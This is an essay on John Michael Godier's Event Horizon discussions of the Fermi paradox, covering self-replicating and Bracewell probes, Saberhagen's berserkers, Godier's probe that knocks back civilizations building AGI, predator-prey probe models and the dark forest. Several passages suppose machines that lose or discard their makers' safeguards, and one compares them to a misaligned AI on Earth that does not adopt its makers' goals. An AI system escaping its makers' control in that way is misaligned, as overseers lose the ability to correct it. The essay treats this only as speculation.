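# John Michael Godier on hostile self-replicating probes and the Fermi paradox

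## Godier, the Fermi paradox and self-replicating probes

John Michael Godier is an American science fiction author who makes documentary videos about space and future technology and hosts the interview show *Event Horizon*. He often discusses the Fermi paradox, the contrast between the many places where other civilizations could have arisen and the lack of evidence for any. Several of the explanations he and his guests discuss involve machines: probes that copy themselves from star to star and destroy life, probes that stop a civilization before its artificial intelligence (AI) can spread, and AI that ruins its makers. The ideas about probes rest on an older argument about how quickly self-copying machines could fill a galaxy.

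Godier published the novels *The Salvagers* and *Rescue at Io* in 2013 and *Supermind* in 2017. He joined YouTube under his own name in February 2016, and vidIQ's *John Michael Godier YouTube Channel Stats* counted 624 videos there by July 2025, mostly essays he narrates. His interview show, *Event Horizon*, got a separate channel in June 2018 and had 376 videos by November 2024, according to vidIQ's *Event Horizon YouTube Channel Stats*. Its guests have included the Nobel physicist Frank Wilczek and the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb. As of October 2025, Wikipedia's *John Michael Godier* lists 481,000 subscribers for his own channel and 325,000 for *Event Horizon*.

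### Missing signals and missing visitors

The paradox takes its name from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, where the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. According to Centauri Dreams (2015), Robert Gray thinks the name credits Fermi with an argument that other people made. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, after the astronomer Michael Hart had published the argument that most people now mean by it.

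People use the name "Fermi paradox" for two questions. The easier one is why we detect no signals. It has plenty of mundane answers, because radio searches have covered little of the sky, at few frequencies, for a few decades. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, cites an estimate, with 90% probability, that up to about 100 signals as strong as the Arecibo telescope's could be reaching Earth unnoticed from within 1,000 light-years.

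The other question is why nobody is here. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson defines the puzzle as the fact that extraterrestrials "haven't substantially colonized Earth yet". Poor listening can't explain that, because a civilization that arose a billion years before ours would have had a billion years to arrive, and it could have left something behind even if it died out long ago. Hart (1975) opens *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* by complaining that scientists tend to disregard information that doesn't come from measurements. He wanted to count the absence of visitors as an observation like any other, and he called it Fact A.

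### Probes that copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, in work published in 1966, after his death. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that copies itself at each star it reaches. It brakes on arrival, then finds an asteroid or a small moon and mines it for metals, ceramics, water and carbon. From these it builds one or more complete copies of itself, including engines and computers, and launches them toward stars that no probe has reached, where each copy repeats the process.

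Robert Freitas drew up a detailed design for a self-replicating probe in 1980. As Ellery describes it, an enlarged version of the Daedalus starship would carry a 450-tonne robotic factory, which would grow to full capacity after landing. Excavators and haulers would feed chemical processors, and robots would assemble the parts. Most of the ship's mass would be fusion fuel, which the builders would have to mine from Jupiter's atmosphere. Ellery, an engineer, thinks that 3D printing now makes much of this equipment unnecessary. His group has printed electric motors using materials that asteroids should supply, though this is still far from a factory that can print all of itself.

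A Bracewell probe is simpler and need not copy itself. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed it in 1960 as an alternative to interstellar radio. It travels to one planetary system and waits there for a civilization to appear. Bracewell expected it to announce itself by repeating our own radio transmissions back to us. We would repeat them back to show that we had noticed, and after some tests the probe would begin its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation.

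In Event Horizon's *Alien Probes, the Fermi Paradox, and What We're Missing with Paul Gilster*, Godier brought up Bracewell's idea with Gilster, who writes the interstellar-research site Centauri Dreams. The conversation dates from early May 2026. In *Przybylski's Star* (2026), posted on Centauri Dreams on 15 May, Gilster wrote that he had appeared on the show "last week", without saying whether he meant the recording or the release. Godier imagined a probe that stays in the solar system for a billion years and then hands over a record of Earth's natural history. They also discussed radio echoes from the 1920s that came back several seconds late, which some people have attributed to a Bracewell probe. Gilster thought a natural cause was more likely but said nobody had fully explained the echoes.

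The practical difference between the two designs is cost. Bracewell probes have to be built individually, one for each star. The physicist Frank Tipler pointed out, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, that the builders of self-copying probes pay for only a few, "enough to make sure that at least one will succeed" in copying itself elsewhere. Copying makes much less difference to speed. Gilster has noted that probes could fill the galaxy in a fraction of its age with or without it.

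### The Hart–Tipler argument

In Hart's version, a civilization sends colonists rather than self-copying machines to nearby stars, and their colonies then launch ships of their own. If the ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light and no time is lost building new ones, the wave of colonization crosses the galaxy in 650,000 years, according to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*. The ships would travel 65,000 light-years in that time, enough to cover most of a disc about 100,000 light-years wide unless the colonists start near the rim. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives Hart's upper figure as 2 million years.

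Hart then considered four explanations for Fact A: interstellar travel is impossible, aliens choose to stay home, they haven't had time to get here, or they visited and left. He rejected all four. Travel looked physically possible to him, a choice to stay home would have to hold for every civilization at all times, the time available was enormous, and he saw no sign of a past visit. He concluded that the other civilizations don't exist.

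In 1980, Tipler replaced the colonists with von Neumann's machines and allowed them about 300 million years to fill the galaxy. Crossing 100,000 light-years in that time takes an average speed of about 100 kilometres per second, roughly six times that of Voyager 1, though people sometimes describe the calculation as one for existing spacecraft. The conclusion hardly depends on this speed. The astronomer Jason Wright has calculated that a wave of probes at Voyager-like speeds would still reach every star within 2 billion years, less than half the Earth's age of 4.5 billion years.

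Building copies adds little to the time probes would need to spread through the galaxy. Suppose a civilization launches one probe, and every probe builds two successors and then stays where it is. The tenth generation has 1,024 probes, and the thirty-seventh has 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, which is more than one for each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars. (Ellery needs only 24 generations because he assumes the parent keeps copying alongside its two offspring, so the number of probes triples each time.) If each copy takes five years to build, 37 generations require 185 years of building.

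Filling the galaxy would take longer than 185 years plus 37 short flights, though, because the probes run out of nearby stars almost at once. At Ellery's local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, a sphere ten light-years in radius holds about 17 stars, and the fourth generation alone has 16 probes. From then on, the time needed depends on how fast the frontier moves outward. A line of probes travelling ten light-years at a time needs 10,000 hops to cross the whole disc. At a tenth of light speed, the flights take a million years, and building for five years at each stop adds 50,000 years. If building took twenty times as long, the crossing would still take only 2 million years.

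This also exposes a weakness in Ellery's case. Some critics expect copying errors to accumulate until the probes stop working. He replies that error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that a machine can detect and repair mistakes, can keep the design unchanged over the 24 generations required. But 24 hops of ten light-years reach only 240 light-years from home, and probes at the far side of the galaxy would be about 10,000 generations removed from the original. Good codes might well preserve the design for that long, but Ellery sets out to show only that they can do so for 24 generations.

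Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. They called his approach solipsistic because it put our civilization in a unique position, and they argued that expansion would look more like slow diffusion than an advancing wave. In later models that built on this idea, settlement can leave large empty regions if some colonies never send out ships of their own, and we might live in one of those regions. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, grants that extra assumptions of this sort can reconcile other civilizations with an empty Solar System, but thinks they suit living settlers better than machines. A probe that needs only rock and sunlight has less reason than living settlers to skip a star with no pleasant planet.

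Others reply that the aliens lost interest or thought such machines too dangerous to build. The usual rejoinder is that a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes, however many other civilizations were cautious. This is a strong objection to any explanation based on choice, but a much weaker one to a physical obstacle that stops everybody, such as self-copying factories being too hard for anyone to build. No one has built one, so that possibility remains open.

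Kipping also extends the argument beyond our galaxy. In his model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance of producing a self-spreading "infection" that moves outward at a fixed speed through expanding space. At a tenth of light speed, with the earliest launches 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies is enough. The model assumes that the places the probes reach stop producing observers like us, so these results apply to aggressive probes and not to ones that leave their surroundings alone.

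Quiet probes are a problem for Fact A as well, because nobody has searched the Solar System thoroughly enough to rule them out. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon at a resolution of about half a metre, and telescopes have looked for objects at the stable points of the Earth–Moon system without success. But Ellery says that finding human-sized artefacts on the 10,000 or so candidate carbon-rich asteroids would require images with ten-centimetre resolution. A small Bracewell probe could easily be on one of them. A self-copying probe should be harder to miss, since it has to mine and build, and Ellery suggests looking among the asteroids for its waste. We can therefore be fairly confident that no colonists are here, less confident about replicators that stopped work long ago, and hardly confident at all about a single quiet probe.

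### Godier's 140 solutions

The evidence is thin enough to allow many explanations. Godier told Gilster that his own running count of proposed solutions to the paradox, "including variations on a theme", had reached 140. He took the number as a sign of weakness in the subject: "that just tells you it's a very unconstrained thing." Universe Today's *Fraser and John Michael Godier Debate the Fermi Paradox*, an undated account from around 2019, reports that he knew of 75, the same number that the astronomer Stephen Webb put in the subtitle of his book on the paradox.

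The tally nearly doubled in those years without anyone finding another civilization. Some of the growth must come from counting variations as separate entries, which can make a list as long as its keeper likes. Still, Godier's inference seems right, because good evidence would eliminate entries, and the list only gets longer. This also affects how to take the darker scenarios he describes, including one about probes that knock civilizations back to the Stone Age. He can tell such a story with relish and count it as one entry among 140, while his own guess is that intelligence is very rare.

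Anyone quoting Godier on these matters has to check what kind of record the quotation comes from. The Gilster conversation has a machine-made transcript, which garbles names (Fermi becomes "Firmeny") and marks changes of speaker without identifying the speakers. For the debate with Fraser Cain, the publisher of Universe Today, there is a journalist's summary with a few lines that Godier sent by email. Audible provides a title and a short description for two interviews with Webb, one with Kipping about whether we are alone, one with Stephen Wolfram and Jonathan Gorard on the dangers of AI, and an episode with the writer George Dvorsky, which it describes as touching on the Fermi paradox and superintelligence. These descriptions give the topic and guest but not what Godier said.

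The dates in the audio feed are no better a guide to when he said it, because the show re-releases old interviews there. The Kipping episode is dated 26 February 2026, yet its description calls a paper from 2020 his "most recent". In the Audible listing for *John Michael Godier's Event Horizon*, an episode dated 4 May 2026 refers to the "recent collapse" of the Arecibo telescope, which fell in December 2020.

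## Probes that destroy or disable civilizations

### Saberhagen's berserkers

The American writer Fred Saberhagen invented the berserker and published his first story about one, *Without a Thought*, in January 1963. The machine in the story is a fortress almost as wide as New Jersey, with nothing alive on board. An unknown empire built it and many others like it to release into enemy territory during a war that ended long ago. Its basic command is to destroy every living thing it meets, and it can turn the surface of a planet into dust and steam in two days. The humans who fight it believe that it uses the decay of radioactive atoms to choose its tactics, so that nobody can predict them.

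This first story doesn't show a berserker copying itself. The later books add that, with automated bases that build more of the machines.

Accounts of what became of the builders differ slightly. The 1963 story says only that they are long dead. The description of the first collection, Saberhagen's *Berserker* (1967), mentions "a war of mutual extinction" between two alien races. In the series' later, fuller history, the machines exterminated the enemy and soon afterwards killed their own builders, who had either never made themselves exempt from attack or lost the exemption through a malfunction. Scientists who argue against self-copying probes similarly worry that the makers might not survive them.

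### Brin's deadly probes

The astronomer and novelist David Brin included such machines, which he called "deadly probes", in "The Great Silence", his 1983 survey of explanations for the Fermi paradox. Brin wanted an explanation to fit the observations and to respect what he called non-exclusivity, the principle that civilizations will differ from one another unless something forces them to be alike. The idea that they all choose to stay at home violates this principle.

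In the deadly probes hypothesis, one hostile civilization builds machines that kill every other civilization soon after it discovers radio, however varied those civilizations are. "It need only happen once," Brin wrote. According to the passage that Science Frontiers quotes from his conclusion, only two hypotheses seemed to him "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity". These were deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers use up planets and abandon them.

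Berserkers could exist even if very few species would build them. *The 'Great Silence'*, an online summary of a lecture on Brin's paper, supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, assumes that at least 100,000 societies have arisen in the galaxy, counting colonies, and that at least a tenth of them sent out self-copying probes. If both estimates are right, at least 10,000 societies launched probes, and we should expect at least one of them to have been hostile. These numbers are guesses, and Wiley's are low only by the standards of people who think civilizations are common.

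The builders need not be hostile. In *Xenology*, Brin imagines a civilization accidentally letting loose something like Saberhagen's machines. Centauri Dreams describes how scouts could turn into destroyers as errors built up in their programming. It also relays Kipping's suggestion that probes might convert planets into computing material regardless of what lived there. It compares this indifference to that of property developers, who don't hate the small animals on a building site.

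Gilster raised berserkers in his conversation with Godier on Event Horizon, just after Godier described his friendly record-keeping probe. The "flip side", Gilster said, was a galaxy that is quiet because something in it hunts biological life. He said the "scary thing" about the idea was that "it does fit everything we know". He explained our own survival by saying the machines haven't got here yet.

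That last step is weaker than the rest. Brin's argument shows that deadly probes are compatible with silence, but so is an empty galaxy. If the probes spread at anything like the speeds in the Hart–Tipler argument, they would need only a few million years to reach every star. So if they haven't arrived yet, either somebody launched them very recently by the galaxy's standards or they are holding back for some reason.

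### Godier's police probe

Godier then told a darker story of his own, which he called an "alien police action scenario". In it, the first communication we receive from an alien probe is an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that burns out electronics. "It EMPs you back to the stone age", he said, to keep our artificial general intelligence from leaving the planet. The message is "You've gone too far. You need a reset." Such probes would be "downshifting civilizations", and we would see nobody because only one civilization ever gets far enough.

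The transcript has no speaker labels, but the story is almost certainly Godier's, because the speaker contrasts it with the "rosy" scenario he told earlier, about the friendly probe. The ending is harder to attribute because the two men seem to finish it together. They agree that the police would probably belong to a single civilization, the first to arise, which watches the others and is "making sure it stays at the top".

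Godier didn't say where he got the idea. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* entry lists similar machines in fiction, including the Inhibitors of Alastair Reynolds's novels, whose very long-term plan may be benevolent, and the machines that destroy Earth in Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987). Bear's machines exist to remove possible threats to their makers. The motive in Godier's story is similar, but his probe attacks only electronics.

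A single pulse probably wouldn't disable a civilization permanently. It would wreck power grids and computers, and a great many people would die in the shortages that followed, but the survivors would still have libraries and would know that the lost machines had once worked. They might rebuild to the same level within a few centuries. To prevent that, the probe would have to stay in the system and fire again whenever necessary.

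The larger difficulty is that Hart's question of why nobody is here applies most strongly to the dominant civilization. It has had the longest time to spread, and it keeps probes at every star where a rival might appear. The only answer consistent with Godier's scenario is that the policing probes are here but hidden. This is possible because a small probe could sit on an asteroid unnoticed. But anyone defending the scenario must still explain why the most powerful civilization in the galaxy has left no visible trace anywhere else.

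### Why life on Earth has survived

A machine that attacks all life would have had plenty of time to reach Earth. Life has existed here for at least 3.5 billion years, and for more than 2 billion years the atmosphere has contained oxygen that a distant telescope could detect. A wave of probes at Hart's speeds could have crossed the galaxy more than a thousand times in that period. Kipping concludes that, because we exist, it seems no one has ever launched an aggressive self-copying probe in the Milky Way. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued similarly in 2013 that even berserkers that copied themselves slowly would very probably have found and destroyed us by now. An observer selection effect complicates this argument, because only planets the machines had missed would have anyone on them to make it.

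The usual reply is that technology, not life, triggers the attack. In Brin's version, the probes already work this way, striking after a civilization discovers radio. If technology is the trigger, the survival of bacteria and dinosaurs is not evidence against such probes. Humans have been sending out strong radio signals for about 90 years, or one part in 40 million of the history of life on Earth, so the lack of an attack in that time is only weak evidence against them.

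I think this reply rescues the idea, but it makes the machines stranger, because they must now keep working and listening for billions of years instead of sterilizing a planet and moving on. A builder that cared only about its own safety would do better to strike early, since microbes can't fight back and a civilization might. The builders must therefore have some reason to tolerate life. Godier's version explains this better than Saberhagen's, because a police force that objects only to AI leaving its planet has no reason to bother bacteria.

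### How close the machines would have to be

If radio is the trigger, the speed of light limits how quickly anything can respond. As an illustration, put a base *d* light-years away and give it craft that fly at a tenth of the speed of light. Our first signals take *d* years to reach the base, and the craft takes another 10*d* years to reach us:

response time = *d* + 10*d* = 11*d* years

After 90 years of radio, an attack could so far have come only from a base within 90/11, or about 8, light-years. Only five known stars besides the Sun are that close: the three of Alpha Centauri, Barnard's Star and Wolf 359. For craft travelling at half the speed of light, the response time is 3*d* years and the limit is 30 light-years, a sphere that should hold about 450 stars at Ellery's local density. At almost the speed of light, the limit is 45 light-years, with about 1,500 stars out of around 100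 billion in the galaxy. The lack of an attack so far therefore rules out very little beyond a nearby base with orders to attack at the first radio signal.

The same calculation shows how dense the network must be to explain the silence. A civilization escapes if it survives long enough to send out its own self-copying probes. Wiley guesses that such probes become feasible 200 to 500 years after a society begins developing advanced technology. To arrive within that time at a tenth of light speed, the hostile probes need a base within about 18 to 45 light-years of every planet where a civilization might arise. That is one base for every 100 to 1,500 stars, which is a lot but not unreasonable for machines that copy themselves.

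Stopping an AGI from a distance is much harder. Suppose the first clear signs of advanced AI leak into space 20 years before an AGI could leave the planet. A base would have to be within 1.8 light-years to respond in time, and the Sun is the only star that close. A craft from Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light-years away, could have arrived about 47 years after our first strong signals, but it would have had to set out in response to radio signals alone, decades before anyone had an AI worth stopping. Godier's police probe must therefore already be in the solar system, or on its way for some other reason.

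Unlike most berserker stories, Godier's scenario includes a prediction that we might live to check. If people build an AGI, it sends machines to other stars, and no pulse comes, then nobody is policing this system in the way he described.

### Whether copies would keep their orders

Both scenarios need machines that follow the same instructions for millions or billions of years. Wiley reports that Tipler conceded the danger of mutation but thought engineers could prevent it. They could build the probes so that any copy with an error in its program fails to start. A simple checksum, a number calculated from the program and compared after copying, might be enough to detect the error.

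Wiley supports this with a comparison to cancer. Filling the galaxy requires about 100 billion copies, while the cells of one human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as often. He concludes that the risk of a probe turning cancerous anywhere in the galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk, even before engineers improve on biology. I don't find the number convincing, because Wiley assumes that a probe is no more likely than a cell to go wrong each time it copies itself, and nobody has built a self-replicating probe to test that. Unlike a tumour, which dies with the patient, a runaway probe could also keep copying itself as long as it found material.

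*The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022) describes a further safeguard that Ellery took from biology. Normal cells can divide only a limited number of times, and a counter in each probe could impose a similar limit, after which the probe's memory would degrade. A second routine would spoil the probe's ability to make the neural networks that further copies need. Cancer cells sometimes get around the biological limit, and according to the article, probes would need more layers of protection.

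With Ellery's limit of 24 generations, probes would spread only 240 light-years from home, whereas probes with no limit can fill the galaxy. So the probes most likely to reach us are the ones whose makers were least careful or whose safeguards failed.

Accurate copying preserves an order to kill as faithfully as an order to explore. Copying errors could make a berserker harmless, but they could also remove the rule that protects its makers, which is one version of what happened to Saberhagen's builders. Wiley thinks that a sufficiently intelligent probe would notice if one of its copies was dangerously abnormal. That may help against accidents, but he explicitly sets aside the case of a civilization that releases destructive probes on purpose. Intelligence wouldn't make those probes peaceful, just as it wouldn't guarantee that a misaligned AI on Earth adopted its makers' goals.

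### Policing the replicators

In Wiley's account, Sagan and Newman argued that a wise and cautious civilization would never build self-copying probes, because a mutation might turn them against their home world or lead them to convert all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls this an important objection, though its proposal avoids it by not relying on unlimited copying.

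Restraint fails if a single civilization is careless, but the same fear gives the others a motive to destroy any replicators they find, and perhaps to stop anyone from building them. Duncan Forgan, an astronomer then at the University of St Andrews, has objected to the idea of a galaxy-wide moratorium. Distance would make one hard to enforce. Given the response times above, a police force only 100 light-years away would arrive 1,100 years after the first signal, and by then the replicators may have left for other stars.

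Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed in 2005 that some self-replicating probes would mutate into predators, which would take apart other probes for materials and so keep their numbers down. Forgan tested this in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), using a simulated network of 500 stars. He linked the stars with a minimum spanning tree, the set of connections that joins them all over the least total distance, and let both kinds of probe move along the links. He modelled the populations at each star with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. In these equations, prey multiply when left alone, while predators multiply by eating prey and die off without them.

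Many of Forgan's runs settled into stable states with large numbers of prey probes still present. In some, the predator and prey populations rose and fell in cycles, but this depended heavily on the settings. He concluded that predatory probes are unlikely to solve the Fermi paradox.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a flaw in the comparison with foxes. A fox can't live on grass, but a predatory probe can still mine asteroids. With *x* for the original probes and *y* for the predators, their equations are:

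d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − B*x*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + A*y* + B*x*

The originals copy themselves at rate α, lose members to predators at a rate set by β, and turn into predators at the small rate B. The predators gain from their prey at a rate set by δ and break down at rate γ. The new term, A, is the rate at which predators copy themselves from ordinary raw materials. Chen and colleagues assume that A is larger than γ, so predators can increase even without prey.

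This assumption determines the outcome. The originals decline whenever *y* exceeds (α − B)/β, and *y* eventually passes this threshold because the predators keep multiplying on their own. In the worked example, α is 1, β is 0.5 and B is 0.01, so the threshold is 1.98 in the model's arbitrary units. Both populations start at 300, so the originals shrink immediately and die out. The predators then grow at a rate of A − γ, or 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, compared with 1 for the original probes without mutation. The galaxy still fills with probes, a little more slowly, all descended from the mutants.

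The equations leave out distance, and Wiley had already argued that distance protects the prey. The original probes move outward as fast as they can, and a predator that appears behind them also has to stop and copy itself, so it can't catch the ones at the frontier. This makes the extinction of the originals slower and less certain than the model suggests, but it doesn't make the galaxy any emptier.

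Chen and colleagues also advise designers against programming a probe to stop gathering materials once it has mutated too far to recognize its relatives. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that a single mutation will produce a predator that feeds only on the original probes. Their advice is meant to keep the probes spreading. Someone more worried about berserkers might accept the risk, since the specialized predators would at least slow the growth of the whole population.

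Probes built to police replicators might do better than accidental predators, because their makers could station them at each star before any replicators arrived. Reaching that many stars takes the fewest resources if the probes copy themselves. The police probes would then be a galaxy-wide population of replicators too, and their makers would have to trust them not to mutate in the ways that Sagan and Newman feared.

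## Explanations without killer machines: the dark forest and rare intelligence

### Liu Cixin's dark forest

Civilizations might also be silent because they fear one another. The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin made this idea famous in *The Dark Forest* (2008), where he compares each civilization to an armed hunter creeping through a forest at night. A hunter who finds any other life can only "open fire and eliminate them", in a passage quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024).

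Luo Ji, a sociologist in the novel, derives this behaviour from the axioms that survival is a civilization's primary need and that civilizations keep expanding while the total amount of matter stays the same. He also relies on the assumptions that neither side can verify the other's intentions across light years and that a weak neighbour may soon become strong.

The argument fails without something like those further points. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online attempt to state it mathematically, gives a counterexample. Two civilizations that put survival first and share limited resources could still cooperate, and would do better to wait than to strike, if each could reliably check that the other meant no harm.

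Distance makes such checks very hard. Asking a question and getting an answer from 100 light-years away takes two centuries, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, also ask whether anyone could translate an alien language. Meanwhile, the neighbour's technology keeps changing. According to PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest* (2024), computing power that followed Moore's law for a century would grow about a quadrillion-fold. Probably no technology can grow that fast for a century, but humans went from the first radio transmissions to nuclear missiles in little more than 60 years.

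The dark forest requires many living civilizations to reach the same frightened conclusion, while berserkers need only one builder and can sustain themselves even if that builder dies out. Smith contrasts Liu's universe, where killing is the rational policy for everybody, with those of Brin's generation of writers, who imagined civilizations hiding from one or a few killers.

The idea therefore fits awkwardly with Brin's principle of non-exclusivity. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier, interviewed by Robin George Andrews for the National Geographic article *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, points out that even cultures on Earth don't behave so uniformly. One faction of one civilization could give itself away by broadcasting a greeting. Even if someone destroyed every civilization that broadcast, the signals would keep travelling. A civilization that broadcast for 200 years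 before its destruction would leave a shell of radio waves 200 light-years thick, still moving outward through the galaxy tens of thousands of years later. The hypothesis therefore requires either that very few civilizations ever broadcast or that we have hardly listened, which is the same excuse every other explanation needs.

Liu's second axiom is a bigger problem for the dark forest. If civilizations keep expanding, one of them should have reached Earth, which brings back Hart's question. If they stay at home to avoid notice, they aren't competing for the galaxy's matter, and they lose a main reason to kill each other. The dark forest therefore explains the absence of signals better than the absence of visitors.

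Godier has said little about the dark forest in the episodes with usable records. In the 2026 Event Horizon conversation, Gilster brought it up and moved on to berserkers within a few sentences. Godier replied with his tally of solutions to the Fermi paradox. Later one of the two, apparently Godier, offered a more peaceful reason for the silence: very advanced civilizations may be so efficient that they waste little energy for anyone to detect.

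The description of Event Horizon's 2019 episode *Why Intelligent Life in the Universe May Be Hidden with Isaac Arthur* covers tightly aimed signals, industrial chemicals in alien atmospheres and other traces we might detect. It doesn't mention hiding out of fear, though the title might suggest the dark forest.

### When a first strike pays

PBS Wisconsin presents the case for striking as a sequence of choices. Civilization B notices civilization A, which doesn't yet know about B. B can ignore A, reply or destroy it. Replying would reveal B's location to A, which might then destroy B. B counts its own destruction as an infinite loss. Ignoring A carries a similar risk, because A may find B later. Destroying A brings only a finite loss, so B should always do it.

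The infinite loss undermines this reasoning. A strike might fail, or somebody else might see it and strike B. If there is any chance of either, destroying A also carries an infinite expected loss, and the comparison no longer favours any of the three choices.

A small model with finite losses, meant only as an illustration, gives a clearer answer. Let *L* be B's loss if somebody destroys it, *p* the chance that A will do so if B leaves it alone, *q* the chance that striking exposes B to a fatal attack by a third party, and *c* the cost of the strike. Assume that a strike always removes the threat from A. Then B expects to lose *pL* by waiting and *qL* + *c* by striking, so striking pays only if:

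*pL* > *qL* + *c*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *c*/*L*

Suppose *p* is 1%, *q* is 2% and *L* is 100 units. The expected loss is 1 unit from waiting and 2 units plus *c* from striking, so waiting is better even if *c* is zero. If *p* were 5%, striking would be better as long as *c* was less than 3 units. For a civilization that values its survival far above anything else, *c*/*L* is close to zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether *p* is larger than *q*.

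A strike might take only a small share of a civilization's energy. PBS Wisconsin imagines a civilization that uses 1% of its star's energy to accelerate heavy objects to a good fraction of the speed of light. Boiling away Earth's oceans would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, and 1% of the Sun's output supplies that in about a quarter of an hour. But collecting more starlight, which makes a strike easier, also makes a civilization harder to hide, because it gives off more waste heat that others could notice. The launch might be even more conspicuous. Smith makes the related objection that if everyone is concealing their abilities, it isn't clear who is left to do the exterminating.

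*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) gives a reason to expect third parties. If we found one civilization nearby, we should infer that there are many others we haven't seen, because two neighbours would be an unlikely coincidence in a nearly empty galaxy. For example, a sphere 100 light-years in radius contains about 17,000 stars at Ellery's local density. One neighbour per 17,000 stars would mean about 6 million civilizations in the galaxy. A single discovery can't support a precise estimate, but even if this one is a thousand times too high, an attacker would have thousands of possible witnesses.

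The value of *p* also depends on what each side believes about the other. If A expects an attack, it has a reason to attack first, and B, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier. Philosophers call this a Hobbesian trap. Jebari and Asker argue that the two sides can avoid it if each assumes that the other is unlikely to attack. In support, Jebari told Andrews that we are still alive even though others could have destroyed us, and that they may be drawing the same conclusion about themselves.

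This refutes the claim that every rational civilization must strike, but the galaxy could still be dangerous. One civilization might estimate *p* at 20%, or might care more about killing than about surviving. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford described one such "nightmare scenario" to Andrews, in which somebody long ago decided to destroy every planet where they found life or technology. That would explain the silence, but it is much closer to Saberhagen's berserkers than to Liu's forest of frightened hunters.

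### Living planets are visible without radio

Radio silence doesn't hide a planet. Space is mostly transparent, as Smith points out, and a civilization can search with telescopes instead of waiting for signals. Humans are already considering one such telescope, which Godier and Gilster discussed on Event Horizon. Placed more than 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, it could use the Sun's gravity as a lens and might show continents, oceans and perhaps vegetation on a planet of the nearest star.

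Older civilizations could presumably have used such instruments to find nearby planets with life, including Earth long before it had radio. Earth's survival therefore counts against the strictest version of the dark forest, in which hunters destroy all life they find, as it does against berserkers that attack all life.

The best reply uses the same model. A planet of microbes poses almost no immediate threat, so *p* is tiny, while every strike carries some risk of exposure. If one star in a thousand has a living planet, the galaxy has about 100 million targets. Even if each strike had only a one-in-a-million chance of provoking a fatal response, a hunter who attacked them all should expect about 100 such responses. It makes more sense to attack a planet only after it develops technology.

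But waiting is dangerous if technology advances as quickly as Liu's argument requires. The speed of light delays a distant hunter as much as a distant berserker base, so the hunter would need a watcher near each living planet to strike in time. That watcher would be something like the police probes Godier imagined, so although the reply explains why Earth's microbes survived, it again depends on machines.

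### Godier's answer and Gilster's

Godier prefers an explanation that involves no hostility. He told Gilster his gut feeling is that "intelligence is just very rare", and he called the feeling "completely unscientific", though he thought it was based on an informed opinion. Of all the species that have lived on Earth, only one became technological, and it took billions of years to appear. He allowed that Neanderthals or other close relatives of ours might have become technological too. If intelligent species exist elsewhere, he expects them to be too far away for us ever to meet.

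Finding one technological species on Earth is weaker evidence about how common such species are than it looks, because of an observer selection effect. Anyone who asks the question must belong to a technological species, so every questioner would find at least one on their own planet even if such species were extraordinarily rare. The selection effect doesn't explain why Earth apparently produced only one. Eyes and wings evolved several times in separate lineages, but technology apparently didn't, although complex animals have existed for more than 500 million years. Gilster was less sure that there had been only one, citing Jason Wright's point that an earlier technological species, millions of years ago, might have left no trace we would recognize.

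The long wait before humans appeared also suggests, but only weakly, that intelligence is rare. In the 2020 paper that Kipping discussed in an interview with Godier, he compared the early start of life on Earth with the late arrival of intelligence and found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. Those odds are much too weak to conclude that we are alone.

Gilster expects to find some form of life almost everywhere, but he guesses that the galaxy has between one and ten active civilizations, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that early optimists hoped for. He thinks a civilization's technologies tend to limit how long it lasts, so explorers would probably find ruins. The dangers he listed included ecological disaster, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

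The two men thought they were largely in agreement, and both pictures do predict that we hear nothing. Ten civilizations spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light-years wide would be about 28,000 light-years apart, so a short-lived civilization would be gone long before a reply arrived. (Gilster also mentioned an estimate by the Italian physicist Claudio Maccone that civilizations are at least 2,600 light-years apart on average. That spacing would leave room for more than a thousand of them.)

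The two pictures differ greatly, though, in how they explain the missing visitors. Gilster's number counts only civilizations alive at one time. Suppose each lasts 1,000 years and there are usually ten. A new one must then arise every 100 years, which comes to 50 million over the past 5 billion years. With only one alive at a time, the total is still 5 million. Unless self-copying probes are impossible to build, every one of these civilizations must have died or lost interest before releasing one that reached us. If Godier is right that intelligence hardly ever arises, there are no such millions of past civilizations to account for. Rarity is the simpler answer to Hart's question, although it leaves open which step toward intelligence is so difficult.

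### Replicators that spread between galaxies

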